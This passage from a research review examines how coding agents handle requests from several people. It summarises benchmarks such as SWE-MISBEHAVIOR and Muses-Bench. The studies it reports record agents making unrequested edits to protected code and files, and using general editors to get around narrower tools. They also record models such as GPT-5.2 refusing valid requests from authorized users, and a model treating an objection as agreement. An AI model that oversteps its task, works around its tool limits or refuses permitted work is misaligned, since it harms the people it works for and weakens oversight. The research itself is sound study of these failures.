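*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on about 7,400 constructed tasks. Each task is a single request, such as to complete a function, delete a file, or run a piece of code and report the result. Software then compares the repository with its original state to find changes that the task didn't call for.

The table gives results for OpenHands (an open-source coding agent) running GPT-5, and for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The third column counts changes the agent should not have made to a function's code or description. In the function-writing tasks, it counts only changes to the description, because the agent has to write the code.

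| Agent | Task | Altered protected text | Left unrequested files | Changed unrelated files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Writing a function | 59.33% | 0.33% | 0.50% |
| OpenHands | Moving or deleting files and functions | 38.00% | 1.50% | 2.00% |
| OpenHands | Running or testing code | 0.00% | 21.00% | 13.00% |
| Claude Code | Writing a function | 2.17% | 4.67% | 1.00% |
| Claude Code | Moving or deleting files and functions | 30.00% | 2.00% | 8.00% |
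| Claude Code | Running or testing code | 0.00% | 79.00% | 8.50% |

These rates come from automatic comparisons, so they are more trustworthy than the benchmark's separate score for following instructions, which a language model assigns. The model's scores matched those of human annotators in only 72 per cent of a 200-item sample.

Neither agent consistently makes fewer unrequested changes. OpenHands altered the description of a function in more than half of the writing tasks, which Claude Code rarely did. However, Claude Code left extra files behind in 79 per cent of the tasks that involved running or testing code. Do and colleagues found similar differences when they put the same model into different agents. With GPT-5, a third agent called smolagents left unrequested files in 41 per cent of the running and testing tasks, about twice the rate for OpenHands. Do and colleagues attribute much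 of this variation to the tools each agent gives its model.

This makes selection errors harder to identify on a pull request. Suppose the 10:09 run updates the changelog and also leaves a new test file. The agent may have acted on Ben's comment or added the test on its own initiative, as agents often do. To tell the difference, an evaluator would have to run the changelog request many times without Ben's comment and see whether the test files still appear.

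Do and colleagues also tried adding rules to the prompt that told agents to inspect the relevant files and stay within the task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rate of misbehaviour rose from 12.77 to 13.02 per cent in smolagents and fell from 18.19 to 17.04 per cent in OpenHands. They had more success with CODE-KIT, a system in which a separate model reads the task and selects a few rules and specialised tools for it, such as a tool that can edit only the body of one function. It lowered the averages to 6.11 per cent in smolagents and 12.31 per cent in OpenHands.

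OpenHands improved less, partly because its agents could still use a general file editor and a command line to get around the narrower tools. Similarly, a tool that could edit only the changelog would keep the 10:09 run from writing Ben's test only if the harness also removed the agent's other ways of writing files.

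## Can models choose correctly between requests from different people?

Chat logs and bug reports rarely show what a model had in its context when it made a mistake. In a controlled test, researchers decide which requests the model sees and which it should accept, so they can tell immediately when it chooses wrongly. The closest test to the four-comment example is Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues published in April 2026 and later extended to newer models. The scores for Grok-3-Mini and Qwen3-4B-IT in the opening section come from this benchmark.

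Muses-Bench tests 26 models on three kinds of office work. In the instruction test, several employees give one model instructions. In the access test, the model controls access to a restricted resource, such as a salary database, and should serve only the people on an authorized list. In the meeting test, the model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend.

### The instruction test

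Each scenario in the instruction test has between 2 and 10 users. Every user has a job and an authority level from 1 to 10. An intern has level 1, a senior engineer 4, a team lead 6 and a chief executive 9 or 10. Each scenario also has an overall objective, such as putting the company's interests and security ahead of personal side projects. In one example, the chief executive wants to stop development of a new model and announce this to the company, while an engineer wants to continue and post about the work on a personal blog.

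The model receives all the requests together, each labelled with its author, and answers once. Yang and colleagues chose a single exchange so that errors from earlier turns couldn't affect the result. Under an explicit rule, the model should follow the request from the person with more authority when two requests conflict, and satisfy both when they don't.

The selection and execution tests use different scenarios. In the 304 selection scenarios, the model only lists which requests it accepts and which it refuses. In the 1,298 execution scenarios, it produces work such as a report or code, and software checks the result against simple limits. A model's execution score therefore doesn't measure how often it succeeds on the requests it accepted in the selection test.

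The selection score is the F₁ score from the opening section, which is twice the number of requests that are both accepted and valid, divided by the number accepted plus the number valid. If every mention on the pull request counts and Ben outranks Ana, the valid requests are again those for the 10 seconds, the test and the changelog.

| Requests the agent accepts | F₁ |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds, test, changelog | 2·3/(3+3) = 1.00 |
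| All four, including 30 seconds | 2·3/(4+3) = 0.86 |
| Test, changelog | 2·2/(2+3) = 0.80 |
| 30 seconds, test, changelog | 2·2/(3+3) = 0.67 |

The agent that sets the timeout to 30 scores lowest because it makes two errors, accepting Ana's request and rejecting Ben's. The agent that accepts every request scores 0.86, although it can't set the timeout to both 10 and 30. An agent can therefore score fairly high even if it can't carry out all the requests it accepts.

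### Scores for choosing and for carrying out

The table gives selection and execution scores out of 100 for some of the 26 models.

| Model | Selection | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.5 | 87.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
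| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1 | 87.4 |

The best models do this task well when the prompt contains both the ranking and the rule, but an average score of 96.9 still allows a fair number of mistakes. If every scenario were the size of the pull request example and the model's only mistake were choosing Ana's timeout over Ben's, a score of 96.9 would mean a mistake in about one scenario in eleven, or in more than one in five if its only mistake were accepting all four requests.

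GPT-5.2 mostly errs in the other direction, accepting only 45.8 per cent of the requests it should have accepted. It chose exactly the right set of requests in only 11.2 per cent of scenarios. On the pull request, a model with this habit might update the changelog but turn down Ben's request for a test, even though it conflicts with nothing else.

GPT-5.2 was similarly cautious in the access test. It never revealed restricted information to the wrong person, but it gave authorized people what they asked for only about 60 per cent of the time. When Yang and colleagues reran these scenarios with the other speakers removed, that rate rose to 99.5 per cent. So the model could recognise a valid request but often refused it when other people were asking for things they shouldn't have. This caution also helped protect restricted information, since the model's privacy score fell from 100 to 68.1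 when an unauthorized user was alone with it.

Moving an agent to a newer model can make it worse at choosing between requests from different people. On selection, GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 57.1, GPT-5.4 74.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.9. Gemini 3.5 Flash is better than Gemini 3 Flash at carrying out requests (92.2 against 83.9) but much worse at choosing between them (75.6 against 94.1).

### When the requests conflict

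Almost every model carried out requests less accurately when the requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 per cent on compatible requests to 86.8 per cent on conflicting ones, so its error rate more than doubled. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, lost only 3 points, from 94.2 to 91.2. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, fell from 86 to 62.

Yang and colleagues also counted how often a model failed to meet a limit set by the highest-ranking person. In 368 scenarios with conflicts, this happened 121 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 95 times with GPT-5.2 and 40 times with Gemini 3 Pro. Badly formatted answers score zero, but they can't explain many of these failures because at least 98 per cent of each model's answers were correctly formatted. In the pull request example, an agent would fail in this way if it was told to follow Ben but still left 30 seconds in the code.

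The conflict may account for only part of the fall. The scenarios with conflicts differ from the compatible ones in other ways too, so the work in them may be harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did no better when they received only the highest-ranking person's request than when they received everybody's, though two weaker models did improve. The section on showing the agent which request to follow covers this test and others that change what the model sees.

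### One organizer instead of several people

The meeting test has a control that more directly tests the effect of having several people in a conversation. Normally, each participant speaks for themselves, and the model must work out from their messages who can attend when. In the control, a single organizer speaks for everybody and answers from the participants' calendars. The participants, their availability and when the model learns about it stay the same.

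The table shows the percentage of meetings that each model scheduled successfully when all availability was known from the start.

| Model | Several people speak | One organizer speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68.9 | 90.3 |

Having an organizer raised success by 15 to 32 points, counting the runs in which the model had to ask for some of the availability. Yang and colleagues conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty in this test. Missing information mattered less. With an organizer, having to ask for availability lowered success by 4 to 17 points for three of the four models and didn't lower it for GPT-4o mini.

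Their conclusion is plausible, but using an organizer changes more than the number of people. A language model plays each participant, with a personality and a tendency to haggle, while the organizer just reads out the calendars. The participants' behavior makes a large difference to success, which fell by 3 to 28 points when GPT-4o mini played them instead of DeepSeek-V3, with the same scheduling models. Some of the organizer's advantage could therefore come from clearer answers, and a single person who haggled might be nearly as hard to deal with as several.

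One failed conversation shows the kind of error that an organizer prevents. Llama 3 70B, now an old model, proposed Wednesday at 10:30. A participant called Rupert replied that he could only do 11:00 or 14:00 that day because of critical system maintenance. The model said there seemed to be a consensus, told Rupert that the time worked for him too, and booked the meeting for 10:30. It had Rupert's objection in its context and mentioned the maintenance, but treated his reply as agreement.

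On the pull request, Ben could act as the organizer by reading the discussion and telling the agent in one comment to keep the timeout at 10, add the test and update the changelog. The agent would then have one person's consistent list to follow. The meeting results suggest that this would help, though scheduling a meeting is a different task from editing code. Ben would also have to do some of the sorting that the team had hoped to leave to the agent.

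### Job titles that contradict the ranking

A model may also rely on its own assumptions about who is in charge. To test this, Yang and colleagues added job titles to the authority levels in the 368 conflict scenarios. In one version, the titles and levels agreed. In the other, the person with the most junior title had the highest level, and the researchers explained in the prompt that authority depended on who owned the task, not on job title. A junior employee or intern had the final say in 294 of the scenarios.

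Claude Sonnet 4.5's execution score fell by 6.7 points, from 70.3 to 63.6, when the titles contradicted the levels. The likely range for this fall is 0.9 to 12.5 points. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B showed no measurable change, but their results are uncertain by about 5 or 6 points in either direction, so the test could have missed a small effect.

This matters to teams where the person responsible for some code isn't the most senior person in the discussion. If Ben is an intern who maintains the HTTP client and Ana is the director of engineering, a model with Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency will sometimes side with Ana, even when the project's instructions say that the maintainer decides. This can happen only if the model knows their titles, which a harness that supplies only names would not normally reveal.

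### How far the results apply to pull requests

Muses-Bench gives the model everyone's rank and instructions for using it. Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of whether models comply with explicit policies. They do not recommend ranking people by seniority in real use, where they think authority should come from things like ownership, delegation and consent. The Claude Code Action prompt from May 2025 gave the model the commenters' names and the times of their comments, but no ranks. Unless a team supplies the ranking in some other way, even a model that scores 97 on selection has to guess whether Ben's comment outweighs Ana's.

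Authority in pull requests is mostly over whether to merge a change. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) describes pull requests as separating the effort of implementing a change from the authority to integrate it. Ben can refuse to merge Ana's branch, but that doesn't mean the agent must take his side while the branch is still hers to work on. A team could reasonably let her try 30 seconds there and leave Ben to object in the final review.

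The instruction test also leaves out two problems that occur on pull requests. Every message in it is a request to the model, so none is a remark like Chloe's. All the requests are new, so the model never has to detect that an earlier run has already completed one. A model could therefore score 100 on selection and still rename Chloe's class or write Ben's test a second time.

A coding agent also has to stick to its choice. The selection test ends once the model writes its list, but a coding agent may read dozens of files and test results between reading Ben's comment and editing the timeout. Sticking to a choice may get harder over a longer exchange. In the access test, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. People in many of those conversations were trying to get around the rules, which Ana and Ben are not, so a coding agent might do better.

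The selection scenarios in Muses-Bench are also harder than the example of two colleagues who disagree about one number, because they deliberately put the model under pressure, with as many as ten people making demands. It is also unclear how realistic the instruction scenarios are. Human raters gave a sample of 60 scenarios from the benchmark an average plausibility rating of 4.18 out of 5, but all 60 came from the access and meeting tests.

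Some of these differences would raise the error rate on pull requests and others would lower it, so the scores can't be converted into an error rate for pull requests. A direct test wouldn't be hard to build. Researchers could put the four comments on a real repository, state the ranking in half of the runs, swap the order of Ana's and Ben's comments in half, and have software check the timeout, the tests and the changelog.

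### Keeping track of who said what

An agent can apply a ranking only if it connects each request with the right person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but ended up involving several people. The review includes reports of assistants mistaking who was speaking or being spoken to, attaching one person's history to another, and merging the beliefs of several participants. The settings it lists range from offices and group chats to cars and care homes, but do not include software development.

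The review by Chen and colleagues shows that such errors occur in many settings, but not how common they are, because it included only studies that described a risk from involving more people. Its two sources for the finding that assistants sometimes put a lower-ranking person's instruction first are also not fully independent. One is Muses-Bench, and the other, *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026), used the same benchmark to test a system that enforces authority outside the model.

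*Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers added a second user to a standard collection of conversations in which one person asks an assistant about hotels, restaurants, taxis and trains. After each turn, the assistant must give the current details of the request, such as the destination and the day. A language model wrote the second user's remarks, and the researchers checked that these didn't alter the request, so the correct answers were the same with and without the second user.

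All five models were less accurate when a second user was present. A turn counted as correct only if the model got every detail right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points from 57.8 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 3.3 points from 62.1 per cent. The smallest average fall was 1.1 points. In some errors, the second user's remarks distracted the model into recording a wrong value, which is close to blending.

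These drops are modest, and the models are from 2024 and early 2025. The extra remarks also made the conversations longer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of a second speaker and more text. On the other hand, the second user never disagreed with the first or changed the plan. Song and colleagues expect more realistic conversations to be harder.

GPT-4o also had difficulty recognising whom a remark was addressed to. In *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*, Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025) gave it transcripts of three people talking in Japanese and asked whether the last speaker had invited a particular person to reply. It was right 80.9 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 80.6 per cent it would have scored by always answering "nobody in particular". Of the 75 turns that did address someone, GPT-4o identified the right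 person in 9.

Speakers in a room can show whom they are addressing by looking at them, but a transcript doesn't record this. A mention on a pull request shows it in writing, so "@agent update the changelog" is easier for an agent to interpret than those transcripts were for GPT-4o. Chloe's comment is more like the turns in the transcripts, because she names nobody and only the context suggests that she is talking to her colleagues.

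*M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that models that listen to recordings often understand what someone said but fail to identify who said it. This may be partly because they guess the speaker from the meaning of the words and ignore the voice, as *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) reports. Written names should mostly remove this weakness. GitHub records the author of every comment, so an agent doesn't have to guess who wrote it, provided the harness passes the name on.

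Labels can be hard to use even when every message is labelled correctly. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Muses-Bench, built long workplace chats for *GroupMemBench*, labelling each message with its author and time. They asked questions on behalf of particular participants, so the same question could have different answers depending on who was asking. The systems they tested stored the chats and retrieved what seemed relevant to each question.

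The best system answered 46.0 per cent of the questions correctly. On questions about decisions that had changed, such as a moved deadline, the best score was 27.1 per cent. An agent that can't tell which decision is current will act on stale instructions. Yang, Lai and colleagues think the errors come partly from how these systems store information. When two people disagree, a system built for one user tends to overwrite the older statement instead of recording each person's view. If an agent's memory did this with the four comments, it would lose Ana's wish for 30 seconds as soon as Ben commented, and the agent would have no reason to explain to her why the timeout was still 10.

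Models score lower on GroupMemBench than they would on most pull requests, because it includes only questions that a reasonably good retrieval system failed to answer, and its chats run to millions of tokens. A pull request discussion is usually short enough to fit whole in the context window, which seems to help. *SPEAKERMEM-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that on SocialMemBench, a smaller benchmark of group chats, a model that could read the whole chat answered about 70 per cent of the questions correctly, which was as good as or better than every memory system tested.

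Zheng and colleagues built a memory system that stores the original messages with their authors and also records who each piece of information is about. If Alice writes that Bob has agreed to something, Alice is the source, but the information is about Bob. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, the system scored 47.9 per cent on GroupMemBench, against 44.6 per cent for a plain keyword search. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the keyword search scored higher, at 46.2 per cent against 42.7 per cent, so recording this distinction doesn't reliably improve the answers.

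An agent working on a pull request needs to distinguish who wrote a comment from who approved the request in it. Suppose Ana had written "@agent raise the timeout to 30, Ben is fine with it", and Ben was the maintainer. GitHub's record would correctly give Ana as the author, but an agent following a rule that favours the maintainer would still need to check whether Ben had agreed. If it treated her comment as his approval, it would give Ana his authority despite having identified them both correctly.

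## Does doing several requests together make each one worse?

Suppose that on one pull request, Ben wants a test for the retry path, Ana wants a changelog entry, and their colleagues want three other changes, none of which conflict. The agent no longer has to choose between people, so any drop in quality must come from handling five requests instead of one.

### How often five requests should all succeed

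An agent that carries out each request correctly 95 per cent of the time will get all five right less often than that. If the failures are independent, so that failing at one request makes failing at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of five successes is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If an agent completes a single request 95 per cent of the time, five separate runs with one request each have a 77 per cent chance of all succeeding, so sharing a context doesn't explain the fall from 95 to 77. If all five requests succeed less than 77 per cent of the time in one context, that is evidence of interference, meaning that the requests make each other less likely to succeed.

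The joint success rate also depends on whether the requests fail in the same runs. If all five always fail together, the joint rate is 95 per cent. If no two ever fail in the same run, each fails in a different 5 per cent of runs, and the joint rate is 75 per cent. A joint rate below 75 per cent therefore means that at least one request has become less reliable than it was alone. But a rate above 77 per cent doesn't rule out interference. If sharing a run lowered every request's success rate to 85 per cent, and they all failed in the same runs, the joint rate would be 85 per cent.

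For this reason, an evaluator should also record how often each request succeeds, both alone and alongside the others. This takes many runs. If the true rate at which all the requests succeed together is 77 per cent, 100 runs can easily produce anywhere from 69 to 85 successes, so 72 would be weak evidence of a lower rate.

### Many instructions for one answer

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested the independence calculation on six models from 2024. The models wrote either texts with up to ten instructions, such as length limits and required words, or short Python functions with up to six style rules. The instructions never conflicted, and software checked the results. The researchers predicted how often a model would follow every instruction by multiplying the success rates of the individual instructions. They did this once with rates measured when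 each instruction was given alone and once with rates measured when the other instructions were present. The table shows the average prediction error in percentage points.

| Success rates used | Writing, 5 instructions | Writing, 10 instructions | Code, 3 rules | Code, 6 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each instruction alone | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| Each instruction among the others | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

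The second row shows that the failures are almost independent. The first row is so far off because adding instructions lowers each one's own success rate. With this interference, the chance of following all of them is close to the product of the lowered rates.

One rule for the Python code limited the length of each line. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99 per cent of the time when it was the only rule and 20 per cent of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97 per cent to 2 per cent. The drop may have less to do with the number of rules than with one of the others, which required an MIT licence notice. The notice has long sentences, and a model that pastes them in without line breaks will exceed the limit every time. Harada and colleagues don't say whether this happened.

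The code passed its functional tests about as often with six style rules as with one, so tests alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also missed much of it. It decided that 65.7 per cent of the texts with ten instructions followed all of them, while the software found that only 21.3 per cent did. A team that asks a second model whether its agent did everything could be similarly misled.

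Newer models can follow more instructions at once, but they show the same pattern. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints on a short text, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a letter to avoid. Averaged over the models, the chance of meeting any one of k constraints was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

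With eight constraints, this gives 41 per cent for each. The models met all eight only 5.7 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, and its rate of fully correct answers fell below 50 per cent at seven constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below 50 per cent at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. If failures are independent, a 50 per cent chance of meeting all seven constraints corresponds to about a 91 per cent chance of meeting each one, so GPT-5.5 was still following most of them. The earlier GPT-5.2 fell below 50 per cent at two constraints, and models released since GPT-5.5 may manage more than seven.

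Vasileva concludes that the collapse comes from accumulation, not interference. This conclusion is about pairs of constraints, where failing one barely predicts failing the other. The main exceptions are constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, if the model writes the wrong number of sentences, it fails every constraint that involves counting them. But each constraint's success rate falls by almost half as the number of constraints rises from one to eight, which is interference in the sense used here.

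Models follow some constraints much more reliably than others. They had little trouble including a required word or avoiding a forbidden one, no matter how many other constraints there were. They did worst at constraints they had to track throughout the text, such as its exact structure. Telling them to plan first didn't help consistently. A second pass to check and correct the text raised the share of fully correct answers by 0 to 11.5 points, depending on the model.

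*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, tested more rules and some newer models. Each model wrote short essays that had to follow 10 to 160 rules. Five rules about length and structure were always present, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the percentage of essays that met every rule. The "minimum" columns show the lowest percentage possible if the rules were independent, assuming that word rules caused every failure at 10 rules.

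| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Minimum if independent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Minimum if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8 | | 91.9 | |
| 20 | 75.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 77.6 |
| 40 | 23.8 | 63.9 | 31.2 | 55.4 |
| 80 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 1.9 | 28.2 |

At 20 rules, the evidence for interference is weak. Gemini scored above the minimum that independence allows, and Sonnet's shortfall could be due to chance because each figure comes from only 160 essays. At 40 rules, both models scored far below that minimum.

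Even this doesn't prove that the number of rules itself hurts performance. The essays had a fixed range of lengths, so each additional required word left less room for the others and made the essay harder to write. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) argues that the field in general has confused the number of instructions with the difficulty of the task. Kutomanov avoids the problem by using rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so all rules are equally hard and none affects the others. GPT-4o mini, now an old model, could apply 37 or 38 such rules before its success rate fell below 95 per cent. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could apply only about half as many.

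### Tasks the model can already do

Requests on a pull request, though, are mostly separate jobs rather than constraints on a single text. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, tested separate jobs by putting several questions that a model could already answer into one prompt, with their wording unchanged. If the model then gets more of them wrong, it isn't because the individual questions became harder.

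They tested Claude Opus 5 and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Four were Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and three were small models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from eight datasets and ranged from one-word facts to competition mathematics. Each prompt contained 3, 6, 10 or 20 questions from the same dataset.

The main test used only questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked each one alone. New runs then measured the model's accuracy on single questions again. A model can get a question right three times by luck, and without the new runs, its later mistakes would look like an effect of the other questions.

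Every model's accuracy fell on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when it answered ten questions at a time. A loss of that size matters more when a person needs every answer to be right. If a model's success rate per question falls from 99 to 92 per cent, its chance of answering all ten independent questions correctly falls from 90 to 43 per cent.

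Li and colleagues also ran the full datasets, including questions that the models could not reliably answer one at a time. The table shows how accuracy changed when the models answered six questions at a time. The figures are averages over the seven open-weight models, plus Claude Opus 5 for GPQA-Diamond. Token counts include the model's reasoning and its answer.

| Dataset | Tokens per question, alone | Accuracy alone | Change with six together |
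|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5,802 | 64.7% | −10.5 points |
| MMLU-Redux (19 subjects) | 1,188 | 82.9% | −7.5 points |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 3,329 | 95.3% | −5.7 points |
| Integrals | 2,416 | 98.3% | −2.5 points |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 952 | 94.0% | −2.3 points |
| OneWordQA (simple facts) | 349 | 86.6% | +1.9 points |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 503 | 66.9% | +2.4 points |

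The OneWordQA average excludes one model that often did not answer in the required format. The eighth dataset, AIME, contains competition problems, and performance on nearly all of them was worse even in groups of three.

The losses behind these averages differ widely between models. On GPQA-Diamond, the worst of the small models lost 25.5 points, the newest Qwen model lost 4.0 and Claude Opus 5 lost 0.9. Opus lost less here than in the main test partly because the groups were smaller. Another reason is that the full dataset includes questions Opus usually got wrong when they were asked alone, so its accuracy on those had little room to fall and some room to rise.

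### Less reasoning for each task

Li and colleagues explain the losses by how much the models reason. They labelled the questions in each prompt and had the models name the label whenever they turned to a question, which showed how many tokens of reasoning each one received. Nobody had set a limit on reasoning, and most responses used less than a quarter of the context window. Even so, the models reasoned less about each question as the number of questions grew. If T(k) is the reasoning that a question receives in a group of k, then roughly

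T(k) / T(1) ≈ k^m

where m is a negative number that depends on the model and dataset. Its median was −0.54. At that value, a question gets 55 per cent of its usual reasoning in a group of three and 29 per cent in a group of ten. The newest Qwen model cut its reasoning much less, with a median m of −0.15, which leaves 71 per cent in a group of ten. These measurements cover only the open-weight models. Opus 5's total output per question fell by 18 per cent in groups of six, so it seems to economise too.

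The models cut the reasoning for easy and hard questions by about the same proportion, which is why the harm is uneven. In an invented example, a changelog entry gets 200 tokens of reasoning when requested alone but needs only 50, while a retry test gets 4,000 and needs 3,000. With the median cut for a group of three, the entry gets about 110 tokens, which is still enough, but the test gets 2,200, which is too few, so that request fails.

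Li and colleagues call a task *fragile* for a particular model if the model makes more errors on it when it shares a prompt with other tasks. They measure fragility by how far accuracy falls compared with running the task alone, with no fixed cutoff. Fragile tasks tend to be the ones on which the model reasons longest when they are run alone. Within one model, tasks' fragility was similar across groups of different sizes, with a correlation of 0.81. Between models the correlation was only 0.24, so a team couldn't safely use one model's results to predict which requests will be fragile for another. Fragility could also guide which requests to group (see the section on whether requests should run together).

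To test whether shorter reasoning could cause the errors, the researchers gave the models one question at a time and cut off the reasoning at about the length it had reached when questions were grouped. Accuracy fell, most of all on the questions that normally took the longest. Too little reasoning can therefore cause this pattern even with no other questions in the context. But the sudden cut lowered accuracy more than grouping did, so the two aren't equivalent, and the other questions might also distract the model.

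A further experiment suggests that accuracy doesn't depend only on how much a model reasons. Li and colleagues tested another open-weight model, OLMo 3 7B, at three stages of its training. It cut its reasoning to a similar degree at each stage, but it lost much less accuracy after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify. Training can therefore help a model cope with less reasoning, even if it doesn't stop the model from reasoning less.

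### Why other studies found little harm

Researchers originally put several problems in one prompt to save money, since they could send the instructions just once. In *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024) tested seven models, including GPT-4, on classification problems such as deciding whether a review is positive. The models were right 75.5 per cent of the time when a prompt contained one problem and 72.3 per cent when it contained several. Some prompts contained 100.

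The models' accuracy was 32 points lower when they had to give the numbers of all the texts with a particular label, instead of labelling every text. An agent also has to pick items out of a list when it works out which comments on a page are requests. Judging every comment in turn might therefore be more reliable than listing only the requests, though the models tested are old and the texts were not requests.

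Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) challenge Li and colleagues most directly in *Reasoning Under Constraint*. They gave OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 questions from 13 benchmarks, either one at a time or in groups of 5, 10 or 15. Average reasoning fell from 2,950 tokens per question to 710 in the largest groups, while accuracy rose from 75.0 to 78.2 per cent. The rise in o1's accuracy, from 75.0 to 77.1 per cent, is more reliable because some of the DeepSeek-R1 results look misplaced. For example, DeepSeek-R1's score on one benchmark jumps from 71 to 98 per cent as soon as questions are grouped.

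Srivastava and colleagues believe that the models reasoned too much when given one question at a time. Sometimes a model reached the right answer but kept rechecking it until it ran out of tokens without answering, which counted as an error. Grouping the questions cut this rechecking short. Telling the models to use no more than 100 tokens of reasoning didn't work nearly as well, because they either exceeded the limit or became less accurate.

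Both groups of researchers therefore saw models reason less when questions shared a prompt, and they disagree mainly about whether the lost reasoning was useful. It mostly wasn't useful for easy questions. Li and colleagues' own results on simple factual and yes-or-no questions improved when the questions were grouped, and o1 also did slightly better on grouped StrategyQA questions.

The results do conflict on GPQA. In groups of five, o1's accuracy rose from 79 to 83 per cent, while every model that Li and colleagues tested did worse in groups of six. o1's gain was only four questions out of 100, so chance could explain it. The models also differ in how much reasoning they waste. o1 used more than 7,500 reasoning tokens per question when it answered them one at a time, so it could lose more than half and still have over 3,000. Claude Opus 5 used 689 tokens in total and had far less to cut.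 But long reasoning isn't always wasteful, since the small open-weight models also used thousands of tokens on these questions and lost accuracy when they used fewer.

Grouping similar questions may also improve the answers. Srivastava and colleagues saw models apply a pattern from earlier questions in a group to later ones. Like Li and colleagues, they took all the questions in a group from the same benchmark. When Wang and colleagues mixed reasoning problems from different benchmarks, the models did worse than expected. Ben's test and Ana's changelog entry are different kinds of work, so a coding agent would probably benefit less from this effect, although it would only have to read the shared code once.

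### Easy and hard requests on one pull request

Requests on a pull request can differ in difficulty more than the questions in these experiments did. A changelog entry takes little thought, but the agent has to work out how the client behaves when a server fails to write a good test of its retries. If Li and colleagues' explanation applies to coding agents, adding Ana's request to the run won't hurt the changelog but could make Ben's test worse.

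The models in these experiments also had to answer everything in one response without tools, so they had no chance to recover from mistakes. A coding agent can run its test, see it fail and reason about the request again. This could restore some of the lost reasoning, but only for requests that come with a check, and no test fails if the agent forgets to update the changelog.

The agent also has to follow more instructions than the user's requests, because the harness and the project's conventions add their own. Kutomanov's survey describes AgentIF, a benchmark that uses long instructions from real agent applications. The best model tested fully followed fewer than 30 per cent of them. If a team's conventions file contains ten rules and the comments contain three requests, the agent has thirteen instructions to follow. If it follows each one 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent,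 it will follow all thirteen in 88 per cent of its runs.

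## What happens when a request arrives while the agent is working?

A coding agent can spend many minutes on one request, and people keep commenting while it works. Suppose the comments in the example all go to one continuing session. The agent starts on Ana's request at 10:02 and is still working on it when Ben's comment arrives at 10:05. Before doing what Ben asks, the agent has to work out how his comment affects the work it has already started.

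### Six kinds of message

The table lists six kinds of new message. In each row, the message arrives while the agent is raising the timeout to 30 seconds for Ana.

| Kind | Example | What should happen to Ana's request |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "Log a warning when the timeout is reached, too" | It continues, with more to do |
| Correction | "Sorry, I meant 20 seconds" | It continues with a different number |
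| Replacement | "Don't touch the timeout, allow one more retry instead" | It ends, and another request takes its place |
| Cancellation | "Leave the timeout as it was" | It ends, and the agent undoes its edits |
| Side question | "Which file sets the timeout?" | It continues once the agent has answered |
| Separate task | "Update the changelog" | It continues unchanged, and the new task follows |

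People rarely say whether a new request adds to the earlier one or replaces it. If the agent mistakes an addition for a replacement, it abandons the timeout change, which is an omission. If it mistakes a replacement for an addition, it changes both the timeout and the number of retries, and the timeout change follows a stale instruction.

Ben's comment contains two kinds of request. "Add a test for the retry path" is a separate task, while "Keep the timeout at 10" cancels Ana's request, provided the team's rule gives the maintainer priority. How the agent cancels that request depends on how much of the work it has already done.

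If it hasn't started on the timeout, it drops the request, edits nothing and tells Ana why.

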